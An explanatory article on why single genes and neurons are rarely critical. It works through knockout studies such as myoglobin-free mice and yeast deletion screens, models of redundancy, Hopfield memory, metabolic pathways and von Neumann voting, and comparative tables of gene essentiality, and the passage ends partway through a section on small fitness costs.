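# Graceful degradation in genomes and neural networks: why single genes and neurons are rarely critical

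## What it means for a gene or a neuron to be critical

Graceful degradation is a gradual decline in a system's performance as damage accumulates. Researchers have described it in brains and artificial neural networks, and something similar seems to hold for genomes, since cells and animals often survive the loss of a gene with little visible harm. A part is critical if losing it alone destroys the function under study, and few parts of these systems appear to be critical. A common explanation is that genomes and neural networks both spread each function over many parts, so no single part contributes much to it.

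A well-known case is myoglobin, a red protein that binds oxygen in the heart and in the muscles that do sustained work. Physiologists had supposed that it helps oxygen reach the cell's energy-producing machinery during hard exertion. In *Mice without myoglobin*, Garry, Ordway and colleagues (1998) bred mice with the myoglobin gene knocked out, which means permanently inactivated, normally in every cell of the animal. The mice were fertile, had normal exercise capacity and breathed normally in response to low oxygen. R. Sanders Williams, the senior author, told Leff (1998), a reporter for the trade publication BioWorld Today, that the team had been trying to make a new model of heart failure.

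Brains pose a similar puzzle, but the evidence is less tidy. *Age-related neuronal loss in the rat brain* reports that rats begin to lose neurons as adolescence ends, well before the age at which anyone has reported detectable cognitive deficits. People may be different. The review *Aging and Alzheimer's disease* concludes from cell counts that normal ageing brings no significant loss of neurons, only subtle changes in particular regions, so the popular belief that healthy people lose brain cells for decades may be wrong. Neuron counts do vary widely between people, however. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* describes how Pakkenberg and Gundersen estimated the number of neurons in the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, for 94 normal Danes and found totals from 14.7 to 32.0 billion. Evidently a normal life does not require the larger number. But growing fewer neurons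 is different from losing them, so this comparison is weak evidence about the effects of loss.

### Genes, neurons and artificial neurons

A gene is a stretch of DNA, and the most familiar kind carries the sequence of one protein. Cells copy that sequence into RNA and build the protein from the copy. Other stretches of DNA are binding sites for regulatory proteins, which raise or lower the rate of copying. Genes also encode these regulatory proteins, so genes regulate one another in a network. In *The Genomic Code*, Mitchell and Cheney (2024) point out that this regulation is mostly a matter of degree, with considerable random fluctuation, and that embryos reuse the same proteins in different tissues. A gene therefore specifies its protein directly but usually affects features of the body only indirectly.

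A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other neurons at junctions called synapses. If enough excitation arrives within a short time, the neuron fires a brief electrical pulse, which travels to the synapses it makes on other cells. A neuron in the cortex can have 1,000 to 100,000 incoming synapses. One pulse at one synapse is generally too weak to make the receiving cell fire, so whether it fires depends on many inputs together.

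Artificial neurons, or units, are numbers in a computer program. Each unit has an activation level, say between 0 and 1, and each connection has a weight, a positive or negative number that sets its strength. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a typical rule for the influence of a unit *i* on a unit *u*:

influence of *i* on *u* = *a*ᵢ × *w*ᵢᵤ

where *a*ᵢ is the activation of *i* and *w*ᵢᵤ the weight of the connection. A unit with activation 0.8 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 0.4; with a weight of −0.5 it contributes −0.4 and pushes the other unit down. The receiving unit adds up all such contributions, and the total determines its own activation. Training consists of adjusting the weights. Ablation, the removal or silencing of a part to see what changes, is easy in such a network: setting one weight to zero cuts one connection, and holding a unit's activation at zero cancels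 its influence on every unit downstream.

### Robustness and graceful degradation

A system is robust if its function changes little when a part is lost or altered. Félix and Wagner (2008), in *Robustness and evolution*, define robustness more broadly, as the persistence of a trait under perturbation, and argue that to discuss it sensibly, one must first specify the trait and the perturbation. Perturbations include random noise inside cells, environmental changes and mutations. A trait may withstand one but not another, and its robustness is a matter of degree.

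One example is the vulva of the nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, through which the animal lays its eggs. It develops from a row of six cells, any of which can contribute. A signal from a neighbouring cell normally induces three of them to do so, and under standard laboratory conditions the pattern goes wrong in about one worm in a thousand or fewer. A worm with only one working copy of the signal's gene, instead of the usual two, still develops a normal pattern.

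Two further genes, *gap-1* and *sli-1*, encode proteins that weaken the response to the signal. Knocking out either one leaves the final pattern unchanged, but knocking out both produces too many vulval cells. From such results, Félix and Wagner infer a curve with a flat middle, where the number of induced cells stays at three over a range of signal strengths. Outside that range, the number rises or falls. Losing one of these genes shifts the worm along the curve but keeps it within the range, while losing both shifts it outside.

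Robustness to a first loss is thus different from graceful degradation, as two imaginary networks of 100 parts illustrate. In the additive network, each part supplies a hundredth of the performance, so performance after *k* losses is 1 − *k*/100. The threshold network works perfectly as long as any 60 parts remain and fails completely with fewer, so its performance stays at 1 through the fortieth loss and drops to 0 at the forty-first.

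Removing one part from each network lowers the additive network's performance by 1 per cent and leaves the threshold network's unchanged. Judged by single removals alone, the brittle threshold network would therefore look better than the additive one, which degrades gracefully. The brittleness shows only when more parts are removed. The threshold network collapses at the forty-first removal, whichever part that happens to be, so no part is critical while the network is intact.

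### Redundancy, degeneracy and distributed encoding

In *Degeneracy and complexity in biological systems* (2001), Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally distinguished two ways in which one part can cover for another. Redundancy means that two or more parts of the same kind do the same job. Degeneracy means that parts with different structures can do the same job in some conditions and different jobs in others. A paper on the immune system, *Network, degeneracy and bow tie*, compares redundancy to a boat with twin engines and degeneracy to a boat with both sails and oars.

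Bad fuel stops both engines on one boat, but few mishaps would disable both the sails and the oars on the other. However, sails can't replace oars in a flat calm. In *Networked buffering*, Whitacre and Bender (2010) identify degenerate parts by this dependence on conditions, since they respond alike only in some circumstances. An experiment in a single condition therefore cannot distinguish a degenerate pair from a redundant one.

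The word is sometimes used more loosely. *Brain's Best Kept Secret* describes two computer models of the small circuit that generates the crustacean stomach's pyloric rhythm. The models differ in their ion channels and synapses but produce the same firing pattern, and recordings from real animals show similar variety among circuits with the same rhythm. There are evidently several ways to build the circuit, but that is a separate question from whether any one version would survive the loss of a neuron.

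In distributed encoding, each function depends on many parts, and each part usually contributes to many functions, without any part serving as a stand-in for another. In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) contrast this with a local scheme, in which a network has one unit for each thing it represents. A distributed scheme represents each thing as a pattern of activity over many units, and the same units take part in many patterns. In their example, a network learns that chimpanzees like onions through slight changes to many weights. Because the pattern for gorillas overlaps with the pattern for chimpanzees, the network's output for gorillas shifts too. The fact about chimpanzees has no single location in the network, because every connection helps to store many patterns.

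Losing one connection in a distributed memory should slightly degrade many memories at once. This differs from losing one of two redundant engines, which has no effect as long as the other can do all the work. Function is then lost completely when both engines fail.

Whether a representation is distributed also depends on the scale. Hinton and colleagues place distributed representations inside specialised modules, and call the arrangement "local at a global scale but global at a local scale." A whole module could then be critical even if none of its units is.

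The vocabulary is less settled in genetics. Félix and Wagner contrast redundancy with "distributed robustness", which can exist where no two parts do the same thing. For instance, if a mutation blocks one metabolic pathway, a cell may still make the product through another pathway that shares no enzymes with the first. Andreas Wagner has argued separately that distributed robustness matters at least as much as spare gene copies in explaining why organisms withstand mutations. *Degeneracy measures in biologically plausible random Boolean networks* lists "distributed robustness" as another name for degeneracy, and the metabolic example fits Edelman and Gally's description if each pathway is treated as a part. The example is weaker support for distributed encoding, because a cell could have two such pathways without any enzyme contributing to many functions.

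A specialised neuron is critical only if no other neurons can do its job. Suppose that fifty neurons fire only at the sight of one particular face, and that any forty of them suffice for recognition. Each of the fifty has a single job, but none is critical. Now suppose that one neuron is the only trigger for three different reflexes. It is critical even though it has three jobs, because losing it abolishes all three reflexes. Protection depends on how many other parts can serve the same function, not on how many functions each part has. The discovery of a very selective neuron is therefore no evidence that an animal needs that particular cell.

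### Critical for what, and under which conditions

Calling a gene or neuron critical is meaningful only if the function is specified. The mice without myoglobin had pale hearts and a pale soleus, a calf muscle, so the myoglobin gene is critical for giving muscle its colour. It is not critical for pregnancy or ordinary exercise.

Geneticists call a gene essential if a cell or organism cannot live or reproduce without it under specified conditions. Most single-gene knockouts of the bacterium *E. coli* survive in the laboratory, but a starving microbe may need genes that it can do without when well fed.

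Whether a gene or neuron seems critical can also depend on what is measured. In *Myoglobin deficiency impairs maximal oxygen uptake and exercise performance*, Zoladz, Grandys and colleagues (2024) returned to the myoglobin knockout after 25 years and tested the mice at maximal effort. The mutants had a significantly lower maximal oxygen uptake and a lower top running speed than normal mice, and they relied more on glucose for fuel at high speeds. Similarly, insensitive tests are one explanation proposed in the rat study for the delay between the first neuron losses and any noticeable decline.

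Zoladz and colleagues conclude that myoglobin is of key importance for exercise performance, which seems to contradict the 1998 paper. On maximal performance, the newer result should prevail. But a part can be important without being critical in the strict sense, which requires that its loss destroy a function rather than impair it. Myoglobin is not critical to running in this sense, because the mice without it still ran, though more slowly.

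The remaining parts can also compensate for a loss by changing their activity, which restores some of the function. Gödecke and colleagues, who disrupted the myoglobin gene independently in 1999, reported several compensatory mechanisms in their mice. The near-normal life of a knockout mouse therefore shows how well a mouse can manage without myoglobin, but it is a poorer guide to how much the protein does in a normal mouse.

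### The argument in four premises

With the terms fixed, the common explanation comes apart into four claims:

1. In genomes and in neural networks, each function depends on many parts.
2. Where a function depends on many parts, losing one of them changes it little.
3. This is why single genes and single neurons are rarely critical.
4. The explanation holds of genomes and of neural networks for the same reason.

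Premise 2 does not follow from premise 1. A chain depends on all its links and fails if any one breaks. A metabolic pathway with no alternative route likewise fails if it loses any one step. A function that depends on many parts is protected only if the parts combine in the right way, for example by each adding a small contribution to the total.

Premise 3 is a claim about causes, and it could be false even if Premises 1 and 2 were true. Spare copies or compensation might provide most of the protection, or single losses might look harmless mainly because laboratory animals face few demands and researchers test them coarsely.

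Premise 4 is the most ambitious. Mitchell and Cheney come close to stating it when they liken the genome to a neural network that generates new examples of what it has learned, and say the genome's distributed encoding makes single changes tolerable. But genomes and networks could withstand single losses for different reasons. Genomes might do so because metabolism has alternative pathways, for example, and brains because they contain very many similar cells.

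## When theory says that spreading a function protects it

Whether Premise 2 holds depends on how the parts are combined, and a few simple models show when it does. Averaging is the most favourable case.

### Averaging over many neurons

Suppose that the firing rates of 1,000 neurons each give an estimate of the same quantity, such as the speed of a moving object, and that each estimate misses by a random amount with a typical size (standard deviation) of σ. A cell downstream takes the mean. Some estimates are too high and others too low, so the misses largely cancel, and the mean of *N* estimates has a typical error of σ/√*N*. If *k* neurons die and the cell averages the survivors, the error becomes σ/√(*N* − *k*). It has grown by a factor of

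√(*N* / (*N* − *k*)).

Losing one of 1,000 neurons raises the error by 0.05 per cent. Losing 100 raises it by 5.4 per cent, and losing 500 raises it by 41 per cent. After 900 are lost, the error is about three times its original size, so the estimate keeps getting worse but never collapses. Barr, Reinitz and Radulescu (2019), in *An in silico analysis of robust but fragile gene regulation*, attribute this kind of protection to the law of large numbers: when many independently varying effects add up, their variations cancel more completely as the number of effects grows.

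Real neurons often share inputs, so their errors are not independent. If the errors of any two neurons have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the mean is σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*N*), and adding neurons does not reduce the σ²ρ part. With ρ = 0.1, the mean of 1,000 neurons has an error of about 0.32σ, which is ten times the error without shared noise and about the same as that of ten independent neurons. Losing 100 of the 1,000 then raises the error by only 0.05 per cent. Shared noise makes the population more tolerant of loss because it leaves most of the neurons adding very little accuracy.

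The calculation also assumes that the downstream cell adjusts to the deaths. If it keeps dividing the total by 1,000 when only 900 neurons still fire, its estimate will be 10 per cent too low on average. If the true value is 50, σ is 10 and the noise is independent, the random error is only about 0.3, but the estimate is on average 5 too low. This error still grows gradually, by a thousandth of the true value for each neuron lost, but much faster than under the square-root formula. Rescaling the sum would be a form of compensation, and a brain would need some mechanism to do it.

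### Hopfield's associative memory

Averaging protects a single number. In *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (1982), the physicist John Hopfield described a network that stores many patterns in the same connections and completes any of them from a fragment. His example was a bibliographic reference, which a good memory should be able to retrieve from one author's name and the year, even if the name is misspelt.

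In the simplest version, each unit has the value +1 or −1, and a pattern is a list of values, one per unit. To store a pattern, the network adds 1 to the weight between two units if their values in the pattern agree, and subtracts 1 if they differ. Further patterns go on top of the same weights. The weight between units *i* and *j* is therefore

*w*ᵢⱼ = Σ *x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ,

where *x*ᵢ and *x*ⱼ are the two units' values in a pattern and the sum runs over all stored patterns. For recall, the units start from a damaged version of a pattern. Then, one at a time and in random order, each unit adds up its weighted inputs and switches to +1 if the total is positive or −1 if it is negative. Hopfield showed that when the weights are the same in both directions, each switch lowers a quantity analogous to energy, so the network must eventually settle.

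For example, a network of 1,000 units might store 50 random patterns and start exactly at one of them. Each unit has 999 incoming connections. The starting pattern contributes 1 through each connection, always in the correct direction, for a total signal of 999. The other 49 patterns contribute 49 × 999 = 48,951 terms of random sign, which mostly cancel, leaving noise with a typical size of √48,951, or about 221. The signal is about 4.5 times that size, so the probability that noise flips a given unit to the wrong value is about three in a million.

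Now cut a random fraction *f* of the connections. The signal shrinks in proportion to the number that remain, but the noise shrinks only with the square root of that number, so the ratio of signal to noise falls to 4.5 × √(1 − *f*). The normal distribution then gives the chance of error after a single update:

| Connections cut | Signal-to-noise ratio | Wrong units, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 4.5 | 0.003 |
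| 20% | 4.0 | 0.03 |
| 50% | 3.2 | 0.7 |
| 80% | 2.0 | 22 |
| 90% | 1.4 | 77 |
| 95% | 1.0 | 156 |

Removing half the connections causes errors in fewer than one unit in a thousand. Hopfield found that removing one direction of every two-way connection multiplied the ratio by the same factor, 1/√2, and he described the failure as "soft". Replacing every weight with its sign alone multiplied the ratio by about 0.8, so the network does not depend on precise weights either. Deleting a whole unit removes only one of the 999 inputs to each other unit, although the deleted unit's own entry in every pattern is lost.

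However, recall updates the units repeatedly, which changes the shape of the decline. Wrong units weaken the signal. If 200 of the 1,000 are wrong, they cancel 200 of the correct ones, and the signal drops to 60 per cent of its full size. If the noise is treated as fresh in each round of updates, a network that has lost half its connections and starts with 200 wrong units has about 28 wrong after one round and about 1 after two. On the same assumption, errors grow in a network that has lost 95 per cent of its connections. Even from a perfect start, it has 156 wrong units after one round, 244 after two and 302 after three. The number drifts towards 500, at which point the pattern is completely lost.

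Somewhere between these two cases, the updates stop removing errors and start multiplying them. In the calculation with fresh noise, this happens when 92 per cent of connections are cut. In a real network, errors travel round loops and return to the units that made them, so the collapse can come sooner. *Chaotic Dynamics of High Order Neural Networks* gives the limit for a fully connected network as about 0.138 patterns per incoming connection, and notes that thinned-out networks store more per connection. Fifty patterns therefore need at most about 362 connections per unit, which suggests that the collapse comes after the loss of 64 per cent of the connections. Until then, the damage barely affects the network's final answers.

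The network has this margin only because it stores far fewer patterns than it could. A network of 1,000 units storing 130 patterns would be close to its limit of about 138 even before any damage. In Hopfield's simulations with 100 units and 15 patterns, about half the patterns survived almost intact and the rest turned into something quite different. Adding more patterns made all of them irretrievable. The cuts must also be spread fairly evenly across the network. *Capacity of an associative memory model on random graph architectures* (2013) derives its storage guarantees for networks whose connections are not too irregularly distributed. If all the cuts fell on one unit, that unit would have no inputs left to correct it.

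Biologists also use Hopfield networks to model cell differentiation, the process by which embryonic cells become specialised. Yampolskaya and Mehta (2025) survey this work in *Hopfield Networks as Models of Emergent Function in Biology*. The model might therefore help connect genomes and brains, but a cell that behaves like a Hopfield network need not tolerate as much damage as one.

### Enzymes in a row

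Cells make many products through metabolic pathways, which are series of chemical steps in which each enzyme works on what the previous one made. A pathway's output, called its flux, depends on every enzyme. But Kacser and Burns argued in 1981 that, under plausible assumptions, the flux barely changes when any single enzyme's activity changes.

Their argument resembles the rule for electrical resistors in series. If each enzyme's reaction rate is proportional to the concentration of the substance it works on, each step adds a resistance of 1/*E*, where *E* is the enzyme's activity, and the flux is proportional to

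1 / (1/*E*₁ + 1/*E*₂ + … + 1/*E*ₙ).

With *n* equal enzymes of activity 1, the total resistance is *n*. Halving the activity of one enzyme raises its resistance from 1 to 2, so the total becomes *n* + 1 and the flux falls to *n*/(*n* + 1) of its former value. A pathway of ten enzymes keeps 91 per cent of its flux, and one of 100 keeps 99 per cent. Geneticists have used this to explain why one working copy of a gene often does almost as well as two.

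Things look different when the enzyme loses more than half its activity. In a pathway of ten:

| Activity left in one enzyme | Flux left in the pathway |
|---|---|
| 50% | 91% |
| 10% | 53% |
| 1% | 9% |
| none | none |

Removing the enzyme makes its resistance infinite and stops the pathway. Lengthening the pathway improves the first three rows but not the last, since a pathway of 100 enzymes also makes nothing if one is missing. A system can therefore tolerate a weakened part but not its loss, so studies of mild mutations are poor evidence about knockouts. This is the clearest counterexample to Premise 2, because the flux depends on every enzyme and no enzyme has much control over it, yet every enzyme is critical.

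Even the tolerance of a weakened enzyme depends on the theory's assumptions. If one slow enzyme supplied half the total resistance, halving its activity would cut the flux by a third, however many other enzymes there were. Grossniklaus, Madhusudhan and Nanjundiah (1996), in *Nonlinear Enzyme Kinetics Can Lead to High Metabolic Flux Control Coefficients*, showed that one enzyme can also have a large share of control over the flux if reaction rates are not proportional to concentrations.

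A pathway can survive the loss of an enzyme only if there is a way around the missing step. In *A Network Model for the Correlation between Epistasis and Genomic Complexity*, Sanjuán and Nebot (2008) compared several ways of wiring pathways. Their basic network has two separate pathways of five parts each, and its performance is the share of pathways that still work. Removing any part disables one pathway, so performance falls to 50 per cent. Adding a spare copy of one part raises the average after a single random removal to 59 per cent, because two of the eleven parts can be removed without harm. Adding a link instead, from the output of one pathway's second part to the middle of the other pathway, raises the average to 60 per cent without any new parts.

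Sanjuán and Nebot also merged parts, so that one part did a job in each pathway. Merging one pair leaves nine parts, and losing the merged part stops both pathways. The average after a single removal falls to 44 per cent, and in their simulations robustness kept falling as they merged more parts. In this model, giving each part several jobs, as distributed encoding usually does, therefore makes the system less robust unless the part has a backup.

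### Voting

The mathematician John von Neumann asked how a machine or a nervous system could work reliably if its components sometimes gave the wrong output. His basic remedy was to run three copies of the machine and accept the answer that at least two of them give. He presented this work in his 1952 lectures, *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, which were published in 1956.

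If each copy errs with probability *p*, independently of the others, exactly two err with probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*) and all three with probability *p*³. The vote therefore goes wrong with probability

3*p*² − 2*p*³.

If each copy errs 10 per cent of the time, the vote is wrong 2.8 per cent of the time, and if each errs 1 per cent of the time, about one vote in 3,400 is wrong. Voting only helps if the copies are right more often than not. When each copy errs 60 per cent of the time (*p* = 0.6), the vote is wrong 65 per cent of the time.

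The formula assumes that the copies err independently. Suppose that each copy still errs 1 per cent of the time, but a tenth of its errors come from a shared cause, such as a faulty power supply, that affects all three copies. The vote now goes wrong about 0.12 per cent of the time instead of 0.03 per cent, and most of those failures come from the shared cause. Adding more copies would not prevent the shared failures, because the same cause would affect the new copies too.

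The component that counts the votes can also fail. Von Neumann showed that if it errs with probability ε, repeated voting cannot bring the error below roughly ε + 3ε². A vote-counter that errs 8 per cent of the time leaves a final error of about 10 per cent. If it errs more than one time in six, repeated voting steadily increases the error until the output is no better than a coin toss. His general construction also roughly tripled the number of components for each extra step in the longest chain of operations, so a chain of ten steps would need about 59,000 times as many.

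He therefore proposed a second scheme, in which a bundle of many lines carries each signal and the state of the majority is the message. At intervals, the lines pass through a layer of three-way majority votes. If a share *a* of the lines is wrong before the layer, about 3*a*² − 2*a*³ is wrong after it. Over successive layers, an initial share of 40 per cent falls to 35, 28, 20, 10 and then 3 per cent, while one of 60 per cent rises to 65, 72, 80, 90 and then 97 per cent. Hopfield's network has the same kind of threshold, beyond which correction destroys a signal instead of restoring it.

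Von Neumann had to shuffle the lines at random between layers to make the inputs to each vote independent, because lines split from the same vote always agree and would add nothing to the next one. Warren McCulloch, a pioneer of mathematical models of neurons, recalled in *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units* that von Neumann was unhappy with the result, since acceptable reliability required better neurons than he could expect in real brains. Voting can make a reliable whole from unreliable parts, but it is doubtful that brains achieve reliability this way.

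### Parts that overlap without being copies

Another drawback of exact copies is that a spare can replace only its own kind. *Networked buffering* describes how degenerate parts escape this limit. For example, a cell might have four tasks, A, B, C and D, that each occupy one protein, and six proteins that can each do either of two tasks, one at a time. The six could be three copies of an AB protein and three of a CD protein, or they could all be different: AB, AC, AD, BC, BD and CD. In both designs, each task has three proteins that can do it, and two proteins are spare.

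A cell that loses two of its six proteins at random can lose any of 15 pairs. In the design with copies, 6 of the 15 losses are fatal, because they leave a single AB protein for both A and B (or a single CD protein for both C and D) while the other group has an unused spare. In the design with overlaps, none is fatal. For example, if AB does A, BC does B, CD does C and AD does D, and the cell then loses AB and AC, AD can move to A and the spare BD can take over D. BD cannot do A, but it makes up for the lost work on A by freeing AD to do it.

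Whitacre and Bender tested this with larger systems of simulated proteins. Each protein could bind at most two kinds of target, all proteins had the same total capacity, and a system failed if it left too many targets unbound. After each deletion, the remaining proteins adjusted their binding in small random steps. The researchers compared systems of exact copies with systems of partly overlapping proteins that had the same total capabilities. The systems with overlapping proteins survived more combinations of deletions, and their advantage grew with system size. They also withstood environmental changes better, especially large ones.

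To find out why, Whitacre and Bender repeated the deletions but allowed only proteins that shared a function with a deleted one to respond. The systems of copies did as well as before, but the overlapping systems lost their whole advantage over them. About half the overlapping systems' robustness had therefore come from proteins with no function in common with the missing ones, which is good evidence for the chains. Most proteins changed their activity only slightly, so a biologist looking for the source of this protection in a real cell could easily miss it.

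The result depends on generous assumptions: that contributions to each trait add up, that a protein can combine almost any two functions, and that its activity shifts readily to wherever targets remain unbound. Real cells have overlapping parts of roughly this kind. Whitacre (2010), in *Degeneracy*, gives the example of two pathways that break down glucose, glycolysis and the pentose phosphate pathway, which can substitute for each other although their overall effects differ. The simulations show that networked buffering is possible, but not how much of it occurs in cells.

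They also seem to contradict Sanjuán and Nebot, who found that parts with several jobs make a network more fragile, but the two models give parts several jobs in different senses. In Sanjuán and Nebot's model, a merged part does both jobs at once and nothing else can do either. In Whitacre and Bender's overlapping systems, each protein has a choice of jobs, and other proteins can also do those jobs.

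### The conditions for protection

Premise 2 depends on at least four conditions. The parts must contribute in parallel, by adding to a total or offering another route, since in a series any missing step is fatal. Their failures must be largely independent. Their contributions must not all pass through a shared bottleneck, such as a single vote-counter. Finally, the system needs spare capacity. Overlap lets a cell use spare capacity more flexibly but does not create it. In the example with four tasks and six proteins, a third loss is fatal in both designs because it leaves three proteins for four tasks.

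Having many parts does not guarantee this protection. Barr and colleagues distinguish systems in which every part matters a little from systems in which a few parts matter a great deal and the rest hardly at all. The second kind can look just as robust in a casual test. If 10 parts out of 1,000 are sensitive, a single random change misses all of them 99 per cent of the time, and it takes 69 random changes to have an even chance of hitting one. Some large language models have individual weights so sensitive that removing one ruins the model.

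When a system's output is an average over all its parts, the variance of that output grows linearly with the number of parts changed. When a few parts are especially sensitive, the variance rises steeply at first and then levels off, because further changes to a sensitive part add little once it has been hit. Barr and colleagues used this difference to test a computer model of *even-skipped*, a fruit fly gene that forms seven stripes across the embryo. They simulated random mutations in up to a tenth of the DNA letters that control the gene, and the variance levelled off. All but a few letters could change with little effect. Longer control sequences had fewer sensitive letters, so length was protective even though it did not spread the function evenly over the sequence.

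## Deleting genes one at a time

Cells could combine their parts in protective or fragile ways, so we cannot determine from theory how often a gene is critical. The direct test is to inactivate an organism's genes one at a time and count how many losses are fatal.

### How to remove every gene

Geneticists first did this systematically in baker's yeast, *Saccharomyces cerevisiae*. Giaever, Chu and colleagues (2002), in *Functional profiling of the Saccharomyces cerevisiae genome*, describe how a consortium replaced each gene, from its start signal to its stop signal, with a gene for drug resistance, so that only cells with the replacement could grow on the drug. The consortium began with cells that had two copies of every gene, because such cells can usually survive with one copy missing. These cells can produce spores with only one copy of each gene, and if the spores that inherit the deletion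 never grow, the gene is essential. Of the 5,916 genes deleted, 1,105 (18.7 per cent) were essential on a rich medium containing glucose.

Each deletion strain also carries two "bar codes", 20-letter DNA sequences that identify it. Researchers can therefore grow thousands of mutants in one flask and count the bar codes at intervals. The more a deletion slows a strain's growth, the faster that strain's bar codes disappear from the mixture.

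Transposon sequencing can identify essential genes without such a collection of strains. A transposon is a piece of DNA that can insert itself at new places in a genome. In a cell with only one copy of each gene, an insertion in an essential gene kills the cell. Researchers create millions of cells with random insertions and sequence the survivors, in which essential genes appear as stretches with few or no insertions. Billmyre, Craig and colleagues used this method on *Cryptococcus neoformans*, a fungus that causes meningitis, in *Landscape of essential growth and fluconazole-resistance genes in the human fungal pathogen* (2025). They found insertions at 1.75 million sites and trained a program to recognise the pattern of an essential gene. The program classed 1,465 of the 6,975 genes as essential.

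Researchers usually disable genes in human cells with CRISPR. A short guide RNA leads an enzyme to a matching stretch of DNA, the enzyme cuts it, and the cell's faulty repair often disables the gene. In a typical screen, each cell receives one guide from a large library. The cells then multiply, and the guides that become rare show which genes the cells needed.

To test whether mice can survive without a gene, researchers cross two animals that each have one working copy of it. A quarter of the offspring should inherit no working copy. Geneticists call the loss lethal if none of these pups survive, and subviable if some survive but fewer than expected.

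Two reviews collect results from several species: *Insights from human NF-κB knockouts* (Pfisterer, Dreute and Schmitz, 2025) and *Meta-analysis of dispensable essential genes and their interactions with bypass suppressors* (Pons and van Leeuwen, 2023). The table also includes results for a mouth bacterium, *Streptococcus sanguinis*, from *Experimental evolution of gene essentiality in bacteria* (Bao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025).

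| Organism | Main method | Essential share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mycoplasma genitalium* (bacterium) | transposon insertion | 80% of 482 genes | Pons and van Leeuwen |
| *Streptococcus sanguinis* (bacterium) | gene replacement | 9% of 2,340 | Bao and colleagues |
| Baker's yeast | gene replacement | 19% of 5,916 | Giaever and colleagues |
| *Cryptococcus neoformans* (fungus) | transposon insertion | 21% of 6,975 | Billmyre and colleagues |
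| Nematode worm | RNA interference | about 25% | Pfisterer and colleagues |
| Fruit fly | transposon insertion, CRISPR | about 37% | Pfisterer and colleagues |
| Mouse | knockout | about a third | Pfisterer and colleagues |
| Human cell lines | mainly CRISPR | 10% of about 20,000 | Pons and van Leeuwen |

The share of mouse genes that are essential depends on how "essential" is defined. Pfisterer and colleagues used a set of 8,565 knockouts, of which 5,641 were viable. The other 34 per cent include both subviable and lethal lines, so the strictly lethal share is smaller.

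Pons and van Leeuwen observe that the share of genes that are essential tends to fall as genomes grow, even though the number of essential genes rises, from roughly 390 in *M. genitalium* to 1,100 in yeast and 2,000 in human cells. Worms, flies and mice don't fit the falling trend, probably because a cell in a dish only has to survive and divide, whereas an animal also has to build a body. The 10 per cent for human cell lines is therefore probably well below the share of genes that a person needs.

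*M. genitalium* has one of the smallest genomes of any organism that grows on its own in the laboratory, close to a natural minimum. Nearly a hundred of its genes can still be deleted one at a time, but it might not survive losing all of them together. Likewise, a yeast cell with only the 1,105 essential genes would almost certainly die, because many of the other 4,800 share work that the cell needs, so it can lose any one of them but not all of them.

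### Why the counts disagree

Estimates of how many genes are essential can differ widely for a single species. *Genetic Background and Gene Essentiality* (Gąsienica, Toch and colleagues, 2025) cites two studies of *E. coli* that found 14 and 7 per cent of its genes essential. For the fruit fly it cites a figure of about 2 per cent, while *Recent advances in the characterization of essential genes* (Liang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) reports that early experiments with random mutations suggested about 50 per cent.

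One reason is that some methods only weaken a gene. RNA interference destroys a gene's RNA copies, but enough may survive to keep the cell alive. Liang and colleagues note that CRISPR screens, which can eliminate a gene's protein, have found more essential genes in human cells. RNA interference can also target the wrong gene, which can make a nonessential gene appear essential.

Transposon methods can make a nonessential gene look essential, either by chance or because its mutants grow slowly. If a library has an average of three insertions per gene, about 5 per cent of dispensable genes will have none by chance. This was a minor problem for Billmyre and colleagues, who had about 76 insertion sites in a typical gene. A mutant that survives but grows very slowly can also become too rare in the pool to detect.

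A strain may be missing from a deletion collection because the gene is essential or because the attempt to delete it failed for technical reasons. The yeast consortium failed to delete 215 genes, and it excluded another 96 sequences because they were duplicated or closely resembled other parts of the genome. These gaps have little effect on the share of essential genes, which would rise to about 22 per cent if all 215 were essential and fall to 18.4 per cent if instead all 96 were dispensable.

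The surviving strains may also have changed in other ways. Giaever and Nislow (2014), in *The Yeast Deletion Collection*, report that 8 per cent of the single-copy yeast mutants had an abnormal number of chromosomes. Deleting a gene can also favour compensatory mutations elsewhere in the genome, so a mutant may look healthy because of a second mutation.

### What a healthy mutant can hide

"Non-essential" means only that the organism can live without the gene under the test conditions. Giaever and colleagues found that about 15 per cent of the viable yeast mutants grew slowly even on rich medium, at 12 to 90 per cent of the normal rate. Roughly 69 per cent of all deletions neither killed the yeast nor obviously slowed its growth. Some of those deletions still altered the cell's shape. When the researchers examined 4,401 viable mutants under a microscope, 673 looked abnormal.

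Other conditions exposed more genes. The team found 62 mutants unusually sensitive to salt and 128 unusually sensitive to alkali, 100 of which were sensitive only to alkali. They also found ten genes that biologists had not known were involved in using the sugar galactose, even though that pathway is one of the best studied in yeast.

Hillenmeyer, Fung and colleagues (2008), in *The chemical genomic portrait of yeast*, took this approach much further by running 1,144 growth assays on deletion strains exposed to drugs, other chemicals and environmental stresses. Some strains lacked both copies of a gene, while others lacked only one, which let the team include essential genes. They found that 97 per cent of the deletions measurably affected growth in at least one condition.

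The result is a serious objection to the idea that most genes do nothing important. But it does not show that nearly every gene is critical, because the team measured optimal growth, and a mutant that grows slightly more slowly in one drug is still alive. The figure also depends on how strictly the researchers screened out false positives. If a deletion with no effect had a one-in-a-thousand chance of appearing harmful in each assay, it would have a 68 per cent chance of appearing harmful at least once in 1,144 independent assays.

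The pattern of the effects is good evidence that many are real. Hillenmeyer, Ericson and colleagues (2010) later analyzed these data in *Systematic analysis of genome-wide fitness data in yeast reveals novel gene function*, looking at complexes, which are groups of proteins that work as a unit. They found that yeast exposed to cisplatin, a drug that damages DNA, needed several complexes that repair DNA. Random errors would be unlikely to cluster in the complexes that repair the kind of damage the drug causes.

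### Costs too small to measure

A gene can matter to evolution even if no growth test detects its loss. Suppose a yeast mutant leaves 0.1 per cent fewer descendants per generation than a normal cell. Giaever and Nislow describe one of the most sensitive growth measurements as reliable down to differences of 1 per cent, so the mutant would look normal on that test.

Now mix equal numbers of mutant and normal cells and let them compete. After *t* generations there are 0.999ᵗ mutants for every normal cell:

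| Generations | Mutants per normal cell | Mutant share of the population |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 15 | 0.985 | 49.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.37 | 27% |
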